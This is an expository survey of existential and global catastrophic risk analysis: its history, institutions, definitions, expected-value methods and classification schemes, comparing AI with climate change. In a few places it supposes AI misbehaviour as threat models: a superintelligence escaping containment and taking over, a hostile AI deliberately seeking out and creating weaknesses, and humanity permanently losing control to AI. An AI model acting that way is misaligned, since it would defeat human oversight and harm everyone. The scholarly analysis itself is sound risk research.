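# Existential Risk Analysis: Classifying Risks, Comparing AI with Climate Change, and Ranking Solutions

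## What existential risk analysis studies and who does it

Existential risk analysis studies events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and how people can make them less likely. Its practitioners come from philosophy, risk analysis, climate science, computer science, public health and several other disciplines. They ask which dangers count as existential, how probable each one is, how bad it would be, and where a limited budget would reduce risk the most. The field's literature discusses artificial intelligence (AI) and climate change more than any other dangers.

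An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the risk of such an event. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers the risk of severe harm to humanity worldwide. Many authors set the threshold for such harm at the death of at least 10% of people, whether or not the survivors recover. Authors still disagree about where to draw these boundaries, and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) writes in *Extinction of the human species* that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition".

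The field has borrowed from disaster research the practice of dividing a risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the event or process that could cause harm, such as a very large volcanic eruption. The vulnerability is the weakness that lets the hazard do great damage, such as a food supply that depends on a few exporting regions. The exposure is the people and systems that the hazard can reach. If an eruption throws enough dust into the stratosphere to dim the sun everywhere, nearly everyone is exposed. A moderate hazard can wreck a fragile society, so an analyst who looks only at hazards will miss some of the danger and some of the remedies.

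Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of ten lives.

### From the atomic scientists to a research field

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but nearly all of them were religious and left somebody alive, on Earth or in an afterlife. The idea of human extinction as a natural event is much newer, according to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field up to 2020. Most scientists doubted that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Even then, they did not agree on any mechanism that could kill everyone, apart from the slow running-down of the universe, until the second half of the twentieth century.

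Nuclear weapons changed that. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb, suspected that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They worked through the physics and found ignition very unlikely. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, call this perhaps the first scientific study of a global catastrophe. Veterans of the project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and two years later the magazine introduced its Doomsday Clock, set at seven minutes to midnight. By 1953, after the first American and Soviet thermonuclear tests, the magazine had moved the clock to two minutes to midnight. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. Their manifesto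 led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have met to discuss arms control since 1957.

Environmental fears grew alongside nuclear ones. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, which used the first computer models of the whole global system to argue that growth in population, industry and pollution would reach a limit within a century. Research on nuclear winter brought the two concerns together in the early 1980s. Researchers found that soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and destroy harvests far from any battlefield. The astronomer Carl Sagan publicized this finding before the scientific paper appeared, and Mikhail Gorbachev later credited him with a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation.

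These scientists generally worked on one danger at a time and traced a single chain from cause to disaster. Beard and Torres date the unified field to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published "Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards". Bostrom treated all the dangers together and shifted the focus from deaths to lost potential, so a civilization that collapsed and never recovered would count alongside extinction. Beard and Torres sort the work since then into three waves that differ in values and methods.

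Two ethical views drove the first wave. Total utilitarianism holds that more happy lives make a better world, and transhumanism holds that people should use technology to surpass their biological limits. Together they make the future look enormously valuable. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy and its neighbors, could support 10^23 biological humans per century. First-wave researchers used the older method of tracing each danger from trigger to disaster, but they also reasoned from their own place in history. The best-known example is the "doomsday argument". Between 60 and 100 billion people have lived so far. If you think of yourself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, being born this early is more likely if the total is 200 billion than if it is 100 trillion, so extinction is more likely to come soon than you thought. Outsiders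 have mostly been skeptical of this kind of reasoning.

The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009 around the question of how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its members adopted longtermism, the view that shaping the far future matters most because that is when most people who will ever live will live. They made expected value central to the field and introduced a Bayesian view of probability, on which a person can assign a probability to any outcome, however thin the evidence, and revise it as evidence arrives. This view led to the use of expert surveys, simple models and individual best guesses. The movement also brought a good deal of money, which Beard and Torres think may have been its most significant contribution. Much of the effort went to AI safety because members judged that the problem was solvable and that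 few people were working on it, compared with nuclear security or climate change. They did not necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe.

Researchers from the earth sciences, disaster studies and public policy shaped the third wave. They treat catastrophe as arising from connected systems, and they pay as much attention to vulnerability and exposure as to hazards. Most are less interested in maximizing future value, and some reject that aim. The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann complained that the field had favored sudden, tidy, technological dangers over slow and messy ones such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity. During this wave, climate change and biodiversity loss drew renewed attention, and AI researchers began to study harms short of a superintelligent takeover, such as malicious use.

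The waves overlap, and many scholars have worked in more than one. The numbering also varies. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) follows the same history but puts Bostrom's work in the second wave, while Beard and Torres put it in the first.

### The institutes

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough credits the institute with the concept of existential risk, although Bostrom's paper came out three years before the institute opened. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed growing administrative trouble with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In a statement reproduced in the LessWrong forum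 post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Oxford thanked the researchers and called the decision difficult, but gave no reason for it.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened in 2011 or 2012 depending on the account, is now the best-known university center that covers the whole subject. Outside the universities, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, in 2011. The Global Challenges Foundation followed in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Other groups study one part of the problem. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters studies how people could eat after a catastrophe, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI work on AI. Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly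 on these risks, but their appendix lists centers at Kyoto University and Peking University among the institutions that focus mainly on them.

Governments and international bodies have started to take up the subject. The United States passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. *Hazards with escalation potential*, published in 2023 by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and three partners, identifies hazards that could grow into global or existential catastrophes when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures. UNDRR and the International Science Council also commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. AI and climate change now appear on the same short lists of risks. For example, the *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026* covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction,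 AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids, according to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns*.

### What the literature covers

The best measurement of the field's output comes from Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalog of scholarly work, for every document with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in its title, abstract or, where available, full text. The search returned 3,437 documents. Software grouped them into clusters by how similar their reference lists were, giving less weight to works that many documents cite. The team then read through the clusters and removed the irrelevant ones, since "existential risk" can also describe, say, a patient's illness. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. Three clusters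 each cover a single danger (AI, climate change or pandemics), one covers new biotechnologies, and one covers food supply and resilience after a global shock. The other five cover the field's founding texts, transhumanism, governance, risk management and how people reason about risk.

AI has the most papers and climate change is a close second, though these counts do not measure how dangerous each risk is. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although scholars have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change. This may be partly because the search found only work that uses the field's two phrases, and a specialist in nuclear strategy can study catastrophic outcomes without using either. The near-tie between AI and climate change likewise reflects the interests of people who write about existential and global catastrophic risk, and most climate scientists do not use those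 terms.

The foundational texts share many references with both the AI and the climate papers, and the climate cluster connects more evenly than the others to the rest of the field. Jehn and colleagues suggest that climate research links ideas about global catastrophe to more general research on risk. Yet only two documents in the climate cluster addressed what an existential risk from climate change would be.

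The field grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications, and about 75% of authors are men, according to a program that estimates gender from first names. A cruder count by Sundaram and Mani in Scopus, a commercial catalog, puts the American and British share at 64.8%, so the geographic finding does not seem to depend on the database. The measured size of the field does, since they found only 455 documents in Scopus for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". They add that much of the work circulates as reports, shared documents and forum posts, which catalogs of this kind miss.

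### The steps of an analysis

A literature that divides into clusters by hazard can tell a reader a great deal about AI or about climate change and still leave open where the next dollar should go. Baum and Barrett propose "integrated assessment" as the remedy: one study that takes in all the global catastrophic risks in order to choose among ways to reduce them. The analyst first decides what counts as a catastrophe and lists the risks that qualify, then estimates how large each one is. Next comes a list of actions that could reduce the risks, with an estimate of how much each would achieve. The final step compares the actions by expected value:

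EV(a) = Σ P(c) × ∫∫ V(c, s, t) ds dt

The symbols have the following meanings:

- EV(a) is the expected value of an action a.
- c is one possible consequence of the action, and P(c) is its probability. The sum, Σ, runs over all the possible consequences.
- s is a point in space and t is a point in time.
- V(c, s, t) is the value present at that place and time if consequence c occurs. The two integrals, ∫∫, add this value up over all places and all times.

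Value is utility multiplied by a discount factor (V = U × D). Utility means something like welfare or quality of life. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and lets an analyst give less weight to some welfare, for example because it lies far in the future. Baum and Barrett set D to 1, so that a life counts the same whenever and wherever someone lives it. With a discount of 1% a year, welfare a century from now would count about 37% as much as welfare today, and welfare a thousand years from now about 0.005% as much. Without discounting, welfare counts in full throughout the roughly one billion years for which Earth should stay habitable.

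An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Suppose civilization either carries on, in which case the total value over all places and times is 100 units, or collapses for good, in which case it is 10. If nobody acts, the chance of collapse is 2%, and the expected value is 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 10 = 98.2 units. A program of food stockpiles would cut the chance to 1.9%, raising the expected value to 0.981 × 100 + 0.019 × 10 = 98.29 units. The program is therefore worth 0.09 units, which is a large amount because 100 units is the value of civilization's entire future.

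The method is contentious partly because of numbers this large. By one of Bostrom's calculations, cutting existential risk by 10^-18 of a percentage point would do as much good as saving 10^20 lives, more than ten billion times the number of people now alive. Some people take this as a reason to work on existential risk, but Beard and Torres point out that one could equally take it as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

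Baum and Barrett have a partial way around the huge numbers, which is to compare actions by cost-effectiveness:

ECE(a) = [P(no action) − P(a)] × X / C(a)

Here ECE(a) is the expected cost-effectiveness of action a, P(no action) and P(a) are the probabilities of global catastrophe without and with the action, C(a) is the action's cost, and X is the severity of the catastrophe. X cancels when an analyst compares two actions, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate the value of the whole future. Suppose the stockpiles cost $100 million and reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points, at $10 million per basis point. A second program that removes four basis points for $20 million, or $5 million each, is twice as cost-effective. But if the budget is exactly $100 million and there are no other options, the stockpiles are still the better purchase, because the second program would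 leave $80 million unspent. Baum and Barrett compare the task to packing a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that fits, which may not include the item with the most value for its size.

The shortcut treats every catastrophe as equally severe, so a collapse from which people recover counts as much as extinction. Also, X cancels only if it is finite, which some arguments about the far future give reason to doubt.

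Estimating the probabilities is harder than the algebra. Asteroids are probably the easiest case, since the physics is simple, past impacts have left a record, and astronomers have surveyed the sky. In 2016, researchers could therefore calculate the probability of an impact of at least 200 megatons, and they attributed most of that risk to asteroids between 300 meters and one kilometer across. But nobody knows what such an impact would do to civilization. Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath of global catastrophes the largest uncertainty in the subject, and researchers have studied it less than the causes.

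Artificial superintelligence, meaning AI with much greater than human intelligence, is one of the harder risks to analyze because it has no track record. Baum and Barrett use a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must hold for a failure to occur. The two main branches are that someone builds a superintelligence that gains the capacity to take over, and that the system then uses that capacity in a way that ends in catastrophe. Each branch divides into further conditions, such as a failure of containment or a failure to design safe goals. Baum and Barrett concede that the probabilities remain uncertain, but the tree at least lets critics see which assumptions to challenge.

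Analyzing risks one at a time would miss how they interact. Spare capacity in supply chains and local food stockpiles would help after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption, so an analyst can recommend them without knowing exactly which is most likely. Estimates of the risks matter a great deal, however, when an action lowers one risk but raises another. For example, a superintelligence might prevent many other catastrophes if its goals are safe but cause the worst of them if they are not, so whether to launch it depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it. Baum and Barrett therefore recommend that analysts assess systems of risks and whole sets of actions together.

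They also want analysts to talk to the people who would have to act, and to update the calculation with what they learn. Analysts then drop any action that no government can take. If a ministry could stockpile grain but would need years of persuasion first, C(a) should include that persuasion, and an action with a lower C(a) may then rank above stockpiling.

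## Choosing what counts as an existential or global catastrophe

An analyst comparing AI with climate change first has to decide which outcomes are bad enough to count. A famine that kills a billion people is a global catastrophe under some definitions but not others, so two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether climate change belongs in the analysis. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, calls the status of climate change as a global catastrophic risk "a significant point of contention". Much of the disagreement is about how much harm warming will do, but some is about where to set the threshold.

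### Lost potential

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

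The classification depends on whether humanity could recover. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, along with "moderate global warming". He includes runaway warming, of the kind that may have happened on Venus, among the possible causes of extinction. In his list, ordered roughly from most to least probable, a badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth and runaway warming comes last.

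An outcome can qualify even if it is unlikely. Bostrom counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because people at the time could not be sure that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it couldn't have. A list made this way can easily include remote dangers alongside serious ones, so readers have to use the probability estimates to tell them apart.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses a finer grid in which scope also covers time. A risk can be trans-generational, affecting many generations, or pan-generational, affecting all or nearly all future ones. Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are both crushing and pan-generational. A climate disaster that ruined life for six generations would not be existential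 if the seventh recovered, however many people had died.

Bostrom defends this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit saw a larger gap between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because only the war that kills everyone rules out all the history that might have followed. Most people see the larger gap between peace and the first war. Someone who gives future generations less weight will find Parfit's argument less persuasive.

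The philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter definition of the same idea in *The Precipice* (2020), where, as Sundaram and Mani report, he defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Such definitions are attractive because they group together irreversible outcomes, including some that people would survive. But applying them requires a view of what humanity's potential is. For example, Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe a future in which humanity survives but never gets close to the greatest control over nature that technology could give it. Someone content with a stable, low-technology world might not see that as a catastrophe. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) call the usual definition "deeply ambiguous" and consider it a poor basis for scientific work until societies have discussed which long-term values they hold.

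### Extinction alone

One way to avoid that discussion is to count only extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, argues that most writers already use the term this way. The US Congress did too in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This definition doesn't require a theory of value to understand, but it leaves out a world in which a few thousand survivors never rebuild and one in which a permanent tyranny rules everybody.

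Climate change is harder to include under this test because some mechanism would have to reach every group of people. *Extinction of the human species* still discusses it as a possible cause, partly because researchers have not ruled out some extreme possibilities at high temperatures and carbon dioxide levels.

Congress defined global catastrophic risk much more loosely, as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without a numerical threshold. A third term in the same law, "global catastrophic and existential threats", is looser still, because the failure of critical infrastructure is enough to qualify. Its listed examples include emerging technologies and "sudden and severe changes to the climate" but not gradual warming, though the list is not exhaustive.

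### Deaths, dollars and resilience

Numerical thresholds are easier to apply, but they differ widely. In a 2008 book, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković counted a catastrophe as global if it caused 10 million deaths (about 0.12% of today's population of about 8.3 billion) or $10 trillion in economic losses. In 2016, the Global Challenges Foundation proposed a threshold of deaths among at least 10% of the world's population (830 million people today). Kemp and colleagues set the threshold at 25% (nearly 2.1 billion people), and they also require severe disruption of critical systems, such as food supply, within years or decades.

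Whether past disasters qualify depends on the threshold. Sundaram and Mani cite estimates that COVID-19 killed between 7 and 20 million people, so it may or may not have passed the 10 million mark. The 1918 influenza easily passed it, with up to 100 million deaths, but that was only 5.4% of the people then alive. Neither pandemic came close to the 10% threshold.

All these numbers are somewhat arbitrary, as their users admit, but Kemp and colleagues give a reason for having two. They call a 10% loss with the same disruption of critical systems "global decimation". They intend 10% to mark a loss with a historical precedent and 25% to mark one without. The obvious precedent is the Black Death. Sundaram and Mani put its toll above 50% of the world's population, which would make it a precedent for a 25% loss too, but figures that high usually refer to Europe alone.

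Analysts who define a catastrophe by its death toll must also decide which causes and what period to count. According to *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, the field requires one decisive event, several simultaneous ones or a single chain of events, so many small, independent disasters would not count. Suppose that heatwaves, floods and crop failures killed 10 million people a year for 83 years, a total of 830 million, or 10% of today's population. An analyst would consider this a global catastrophe if they treated the disasters as a single chain of events that began with greenhouse gas emissions, but not if they treated each disaster as separate.

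In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh instead defined a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system, meaning its ability to withstand a shock and recover, and leaves it in a significantly worse state. A disaster that killed 5% of humanity could qualify if it also permanently broke the trade in fuel and fertilizer, while one that killed 12% might not if institutions kept working. This definition is closer than a death count to what most people fear about a catastrophe, but nobody knows where the limit of resilience lies, and a society may find out only by crossing it. *Integrating the Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk Paradigms* (2020), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, explains that the question for climate change is whether pushing the environment past its limits would also push civilization past its own.

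Analysts also need to say whether the two categories overlap. Sundaram and Mani call existential risks a subset of global catastrophic risks, but their working definition of global catastrophic risks covers only events from which people could recover. If the chance of a global catastrophe is 3% and the chance of an existential one is 1%, the chance of either is 3% when the first figure includes the second, and 4% when the categories are separate and at most one catastrophe occurs.

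### Existential for whom?

Politicians and climate activists often call climate change an existential threat without meaning that humanity will die out. *The existential risk space of climate change* (Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022) offers a definition that fits this usage better. A risk is existential if it threatens the existence of a subject, which can be a person, a community, a state or humanity. It must threaten survival or basic needs such as water, food, health and shelter, and a loss of well-being is usually not enough.

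Under this definition, sea-level rise can be an existential risk to a small island state, whatever it does to the rest of the world. The 2021 floods in western Europe were existential for some small communities in Germany but not for German society. Huggel and colleagues allow exceptions to the rule about well-being. For instance, some Indigenous people in the Andes say that losing the glaciers would end their community.

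The definition includes losses that the global thresholds miss, so a president of an island state and a philosopher at Oxford can both use "existential" correctly and mean different things. It does not put those losses on the same scale as global ones, though. Huggel and colleagues insist that anyone who calls a risk existential should specify for whom. An analyst who doesn't could rank the loss of one country alongside the loss of every country.

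### Two test cases

Two invented cases show how much the definitions matter. In the first, climate change causes a famine that kills 15% of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people, and the survivors then rebuild. In the second, people permanently lose control of the world to an AI system, but nobody dies.

| Definition | Famine kills 15%, then recovery | Permanent loss of control to AI, no deaths |
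|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2002: global and terminal | No | Probably |
| Bostrom 2013: pan-generational and crushing | No | If life becomes drastically worse or potential is lost |
| Ord: long-term potential destroyed | No | Probably |
| U.S. Code, existential risk: extinction | No | No |
| U.S. Code, global catastrophic risk: civilization harmed or set back | Yes | Probably |
| Bostrom and Ćirković: 10 million deaths or $10 trillion lost | Yes | Only if the economic loss is large enough |
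| Global Challenges Foundation: 10% dead | Yes | No |
| Kemp and colleagues: 25% dead and critical systems disrupted | No | No |
| Baum and Handoh: resilience exceeded | Depends on how far society breaks down | Probably |
| Huggel and colleagues: survival or basic needs threatened | Yes, for many people and communities | Perhaps for states |

The famine is a global catastrophe at the 10% threshold but only a "global decimation" under Kemp and colleagues' definitions. It is not an existential catastrophe under any definition that applies to humanity as a whole. The AI case meets most of the tests based on lost potential but none based on deaths. Choosing the 10% threshold therefore puts climate change ahead in this comparison before the analyst estimates any probabilities, while choosing Ord's definition puts AI ahead.

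People disagree about the "probably" entries. An AI system that kept everyone healthy, rich and free to live as they liked would have taken away human control, but it would not obviously have destroyed humanity's potential. Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life rather than our biological species, so a flourishing civilization of machines might count as a continuation of it. People who think self-government is a large part of what makes the future worth having will reject both suggestions.

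The famine could still matter to someone who cares only about existential risk, because it could contribute to a worse catastrophe by leading to a nuclear war or leaving the survivors unable to cope with a later pandemic. Kemp and colleagues allow for this by calling a hazard an "extinction threat" if it is a plausible and significant contributor to the total risk of extinction, even if it could not kill everyone by itself. To compare AI with climate change, it therefore seems best to estimate both hazards against two thresholds, mass death and permanent loss, and to count indirect contributions to each.

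### Two probabilities for volcanoes

Mixing thresholds can make estimates seem to disagree when they may not. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcanic eruption at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. In a 2022 *Nature* article, the volcanologists Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani gave a figure of 1 in 6. Sundaram and Mani present these in their review as rival estimates of the same risk, and use the gap to argue that speculative figures like Ord's can lead funders to neglect volcanoes.

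The figures describe different events. According to a University of Cambridge statement on the article, 1 in 6 is the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years. The estimate comes from traces of sulfur in ancient ice, which suggest that such an eruption happens about once every 625 years (100 / 625 = 0.16, or roughly 1 in 6). The last one, in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the world by about a degree, and the crop failures that followed led to famine and epidemics. Civilization survived the disaster, and the local deaths amounted to about 0.01% of a world population of roughly one billion.

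Ord's figure is the chance that an eruption permanently destroys humanity's potential. The two numbers are compatible if about one in 1,700 eruptions of magnitude 7 or above would do that, since 1/6 × 1/1,700 is roughly 1 in 10,000. Because the frequency of eruptions alone can't settle whether Ord is too optimistic, someone who thinks he is would have to argue that the proportion is higher, perhaps because modern trade has made societies more vulnerable.

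Cassidy and Mani's practical argument holds even if Ord is right. Mani says a giant eruption is hundreds of times more likely than the impact of an asteroid one kilometer across, which would have similar effects on the climate. Yet governments spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on asteroids and very little on preparing for eruptions. Because the two events would be similarly severe, the comparison is a fair reason to spend more on volcanoes.

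The same mistake is easy to make with climate change. Kemp and colleagues define "extreme climate change" by temperature rather than deaths, as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100. To compare the probability of that much warming with the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, an analyst also needs to estimate how likely the warming is to cause an existential catastrophe.

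## Classifying the risks

After choosing a threshold, an analyst lists the risks that could cross it and sorts them. Most people sort by hazard, with AI in one group and climate change in another. Toby Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that these "silos" hide conditions that affect several risks. War between great powers, for example, might not destroy humanity's potential by itself, but it makes other catastrophes more likely. Ord similarly thinks climate change matters more as a risk factor than as a direct cause of existential catastrophe.

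Researchers have sorted risks by how they end, where they come from, how they spread, how fast they develop and why people fail to stop them. AI and climate change fall in the same group under some schemes but not others, so the choice of scheme affects which remedies an analyst thinks of first.

### By outcome

In 2002, Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes by the state they leave humanity in. His categories depend on the idea of posthumanity, a stage when people or their descendants have used technology to gain abilities far beyond today's.

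- A **bang** is a relatively sudden extinction that results from an accident or a deliberate act, such as the release of an engineered virus.
- A **crunch** leaves people alive but permanently unable to reach the posthuman stage. For example, civilization might collapse after using up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract, so that the survivors could not rebuild it.
- A **shriek** is a posthuman future that achieves only a narrow part of what would be possible and desirable. This could happen if the owners of the first superintelligence imposed their own peculiar values on everyone.
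- A **whimper** is a posthuman civilization that gradually loses nearly everything people value. Competition to colonize space might, for instance, favor colonists who spend all their resources on sending out more colonists.

The scheme helps an analyst remember that extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. It is less useful for sorting hazards, because one hazard can have several outcomes. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence under bangs, because it might kill everyone, and again under shrieks, because it might take over and carry out the wrong goals. He classes runaway warming as a bang but lists ecological destruction among the causes of a crunch, and moderate warming falls outside the scheme. A bang has to be fairly sudden and a crunch leaves people alive, so a decline to extinction over several centuries has no obvious place in the scheme either.

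Bostrom replaced these categories in 2013 with four classes based on technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible levels. Human extinction means dying out before that point, at any speed, which closes the gap in the earlier categories. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilization collapses for good, levels off, or endlessly collapses and recovers. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a way that irreversibly wastes most of the possible value. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity in good shape but later loses its prospects. Bostrom thinks people today can ignore this last class for practical purposes, since all they can do about it is help humanity reach maturity in good condition.

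An observer could identify extinction or stagnation without deciding what is valuable, but identifying the other two classes requires a value judgment. Bostrom's example of a flawed realization is a future in which machines without consciousness replace people and build a rich civilization that nobody is there to enjoy. An analyst who doubts that value depends on consciousness might not call this future flawed, even if they agreed with Bostrom on every fact about it.

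Bostrom's "humanity" can include machines, which also leads to a classification that most people would find strange. If an AI system killed every human and then built a technologically mature civilization of its own, this would count as a flawed realization rather than human extinction on a literal reading of the 2013 definitions.

Permanent stagnation is the important class of risk for climate change, and Bostrom sets a demanding standard for it. One might expect people to rebuild civilization eventually even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts an unrecovered collapse needs to explain what would prevent recovery. An endless cycle of collapses is even harder to explain, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every civilization, too weak to kill everyone, and able to recur whatever people had learned from the previous collapse.

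*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) uses three simpler classes: extinction, in which no humans remain; unrecoverable collapse, in which civilization is gone; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization continues in a terrible form with little or no value. When Fitch asked for examples, Ord described an environment so ruined that people could only live as foragers, and a totalitarian regime that enslaved the whole world.

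Ord further divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to the entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, most people want it, although it lacks something essential. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants it, but no one can escape it by acting alone. Each person might keep using up a scarce resource, for example, because their own restraint would make no difference. Climate change has a similar structure, although the entry does not mention it.

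Ord's classes are easier to apply than Bostrom's because they don't require a theory of technological maturity, but what counts as a dystopia still depends on one's moral view. The EA Forum entry gives the example of a world where everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged people do today. A classical utilitarian might consider that world dystopian because it falls so far short of the best possible one.

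An analyst who sorts risks by outcome learns how much is at stake but very little about what to do. An engineered virus and a hostile AI system could both cause extinction, but a vaccine would help only against the virus. Sundaram and Mani therefore prefer to classify risks by cause and process, which they think is a better guide to prevention.

### By origin

The oldest classification separates natural risks, such as asteroids, from human-made ones, such as nuclear weapons. Humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes for about 200,000 years, so the chance that one will kill everyone in a given year must be low. This argument doesn't extend to nuclear weapons or advanced AI, because humans have no comparable record of surviving them.

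Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, shows the argument with a formula for estimating the probability of something that has never happened:

P = 1 / (3n)

Here n is the number of years without the event and P is its estimated probability per year. With n = 200,000, P is about 2 in a million, or roughly 0.2% per thousand years. Nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years when Baum wrote, which gives about 0.4% per year. This figure is much higher because a 77-year record can't rule out much, so it doesn't show that nuclear war is likely to kill everyone.

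Baum objects that the formula assumes a constant risk. The hazards have probably changed little over human history, but the people facing them have changed a great deal. For example, a solar storm would not have affected a band of foragers, but it could damage the power grids on which billions of people now depend. People also influence every part of a "natural" risk. They can change the hazard by deflecting an asteroid, their exposure by building refuges, and their vulnerability by keeping more or less spare capacity in the economy.

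The long record also concerns extinction and provides little evidence about the collapse of civilization. Civilization in any form is only about 10,000 years old. Putting that number into the same formula gives about 3 in 100,000 per year, 20 times the figure for extinction, and today's global civilization is much younger. How much this matters depends on whether survivors would recover. Bostrom and Ord think they very probably would, while Baum and several colleagues were less optimistic in a 2019 paper. Baum concludes there is a case for giving up the distinction between natural and human-made risks.

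The objection seems stronger for collapse than for extinction. Modern societies depend on fragile systems, but eight billion people spread over every continent are probably harder to wipe out than a small population of foragers. Humanity's survival record is therefore still some reassurance that asteroids and volcanoes won't cause extinction, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the damage they could do to civilization.

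Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review instead divides risks into exogenous ones, which are broadly unrelated to human activity, and endogenous ones, which human activity causes or closely influences. In Sundaram and Mani's summary, the exogenous risks are volcanoes, space weather and asteroids, all with low potential to cause extinction. The endogenous risks are climate change and environmental degradation, biological agents, nuclear war, AI and unknown future technologies, and their potential to cause extinction is much more uncertain. Ó hÉigeartaigh discusses natural pandemics together with engineered ones as endogenous risks, whereas Baum includes natural pandemics among the natural risks.

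AI and climate change are both human-made and endogenous, so classifying them by origin does not help in choosing between them. Their origin does mean that humanity's long survival is little reassurance about either, and that people could in principle stop either one at its source, which they cannot do with a volcano.

### By pathway

Other researchers classify a risk by the steps that lead from a hazard to a catastrophe. The legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas did this in 2018 by extending the division of risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Sundaram and Mani give the standard form, in which risk is hazard multiplied by vulnerability. Liu, Lauta and Maas add that either factor can be "existential", so a moderate hazard could cause an existential catastrophe if it struck an extremely vulnerable society.

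Sundaram and Mani describe a 2021 study, led by Mani, that applied this idea to volcanoes. It looked for "pinch points" where volcanoes are close to shipping lanes, submarine cables and other systems the whole world relies on. A fairly ordinary eruption at a pinch point might do more harm worldwide than a much larger one elsewhere. An analyst who ranked volcanoes only by eruption size would miss this.

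Multiplying the factors is mostly a way to organize one's thoughts, since nobody has a scale for measuring existential vulnerability. The factors can also be hard to tell apart. If a country runs its power grid with AI systems that nobody fully understands, those systems could be a hazard, a vulnerability or both. A hostile AI system adds a further difficulty because, unlike a drought, it could search for weaknesses and deliberately create new ones.

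#### Critical systems, spread and failed prevention

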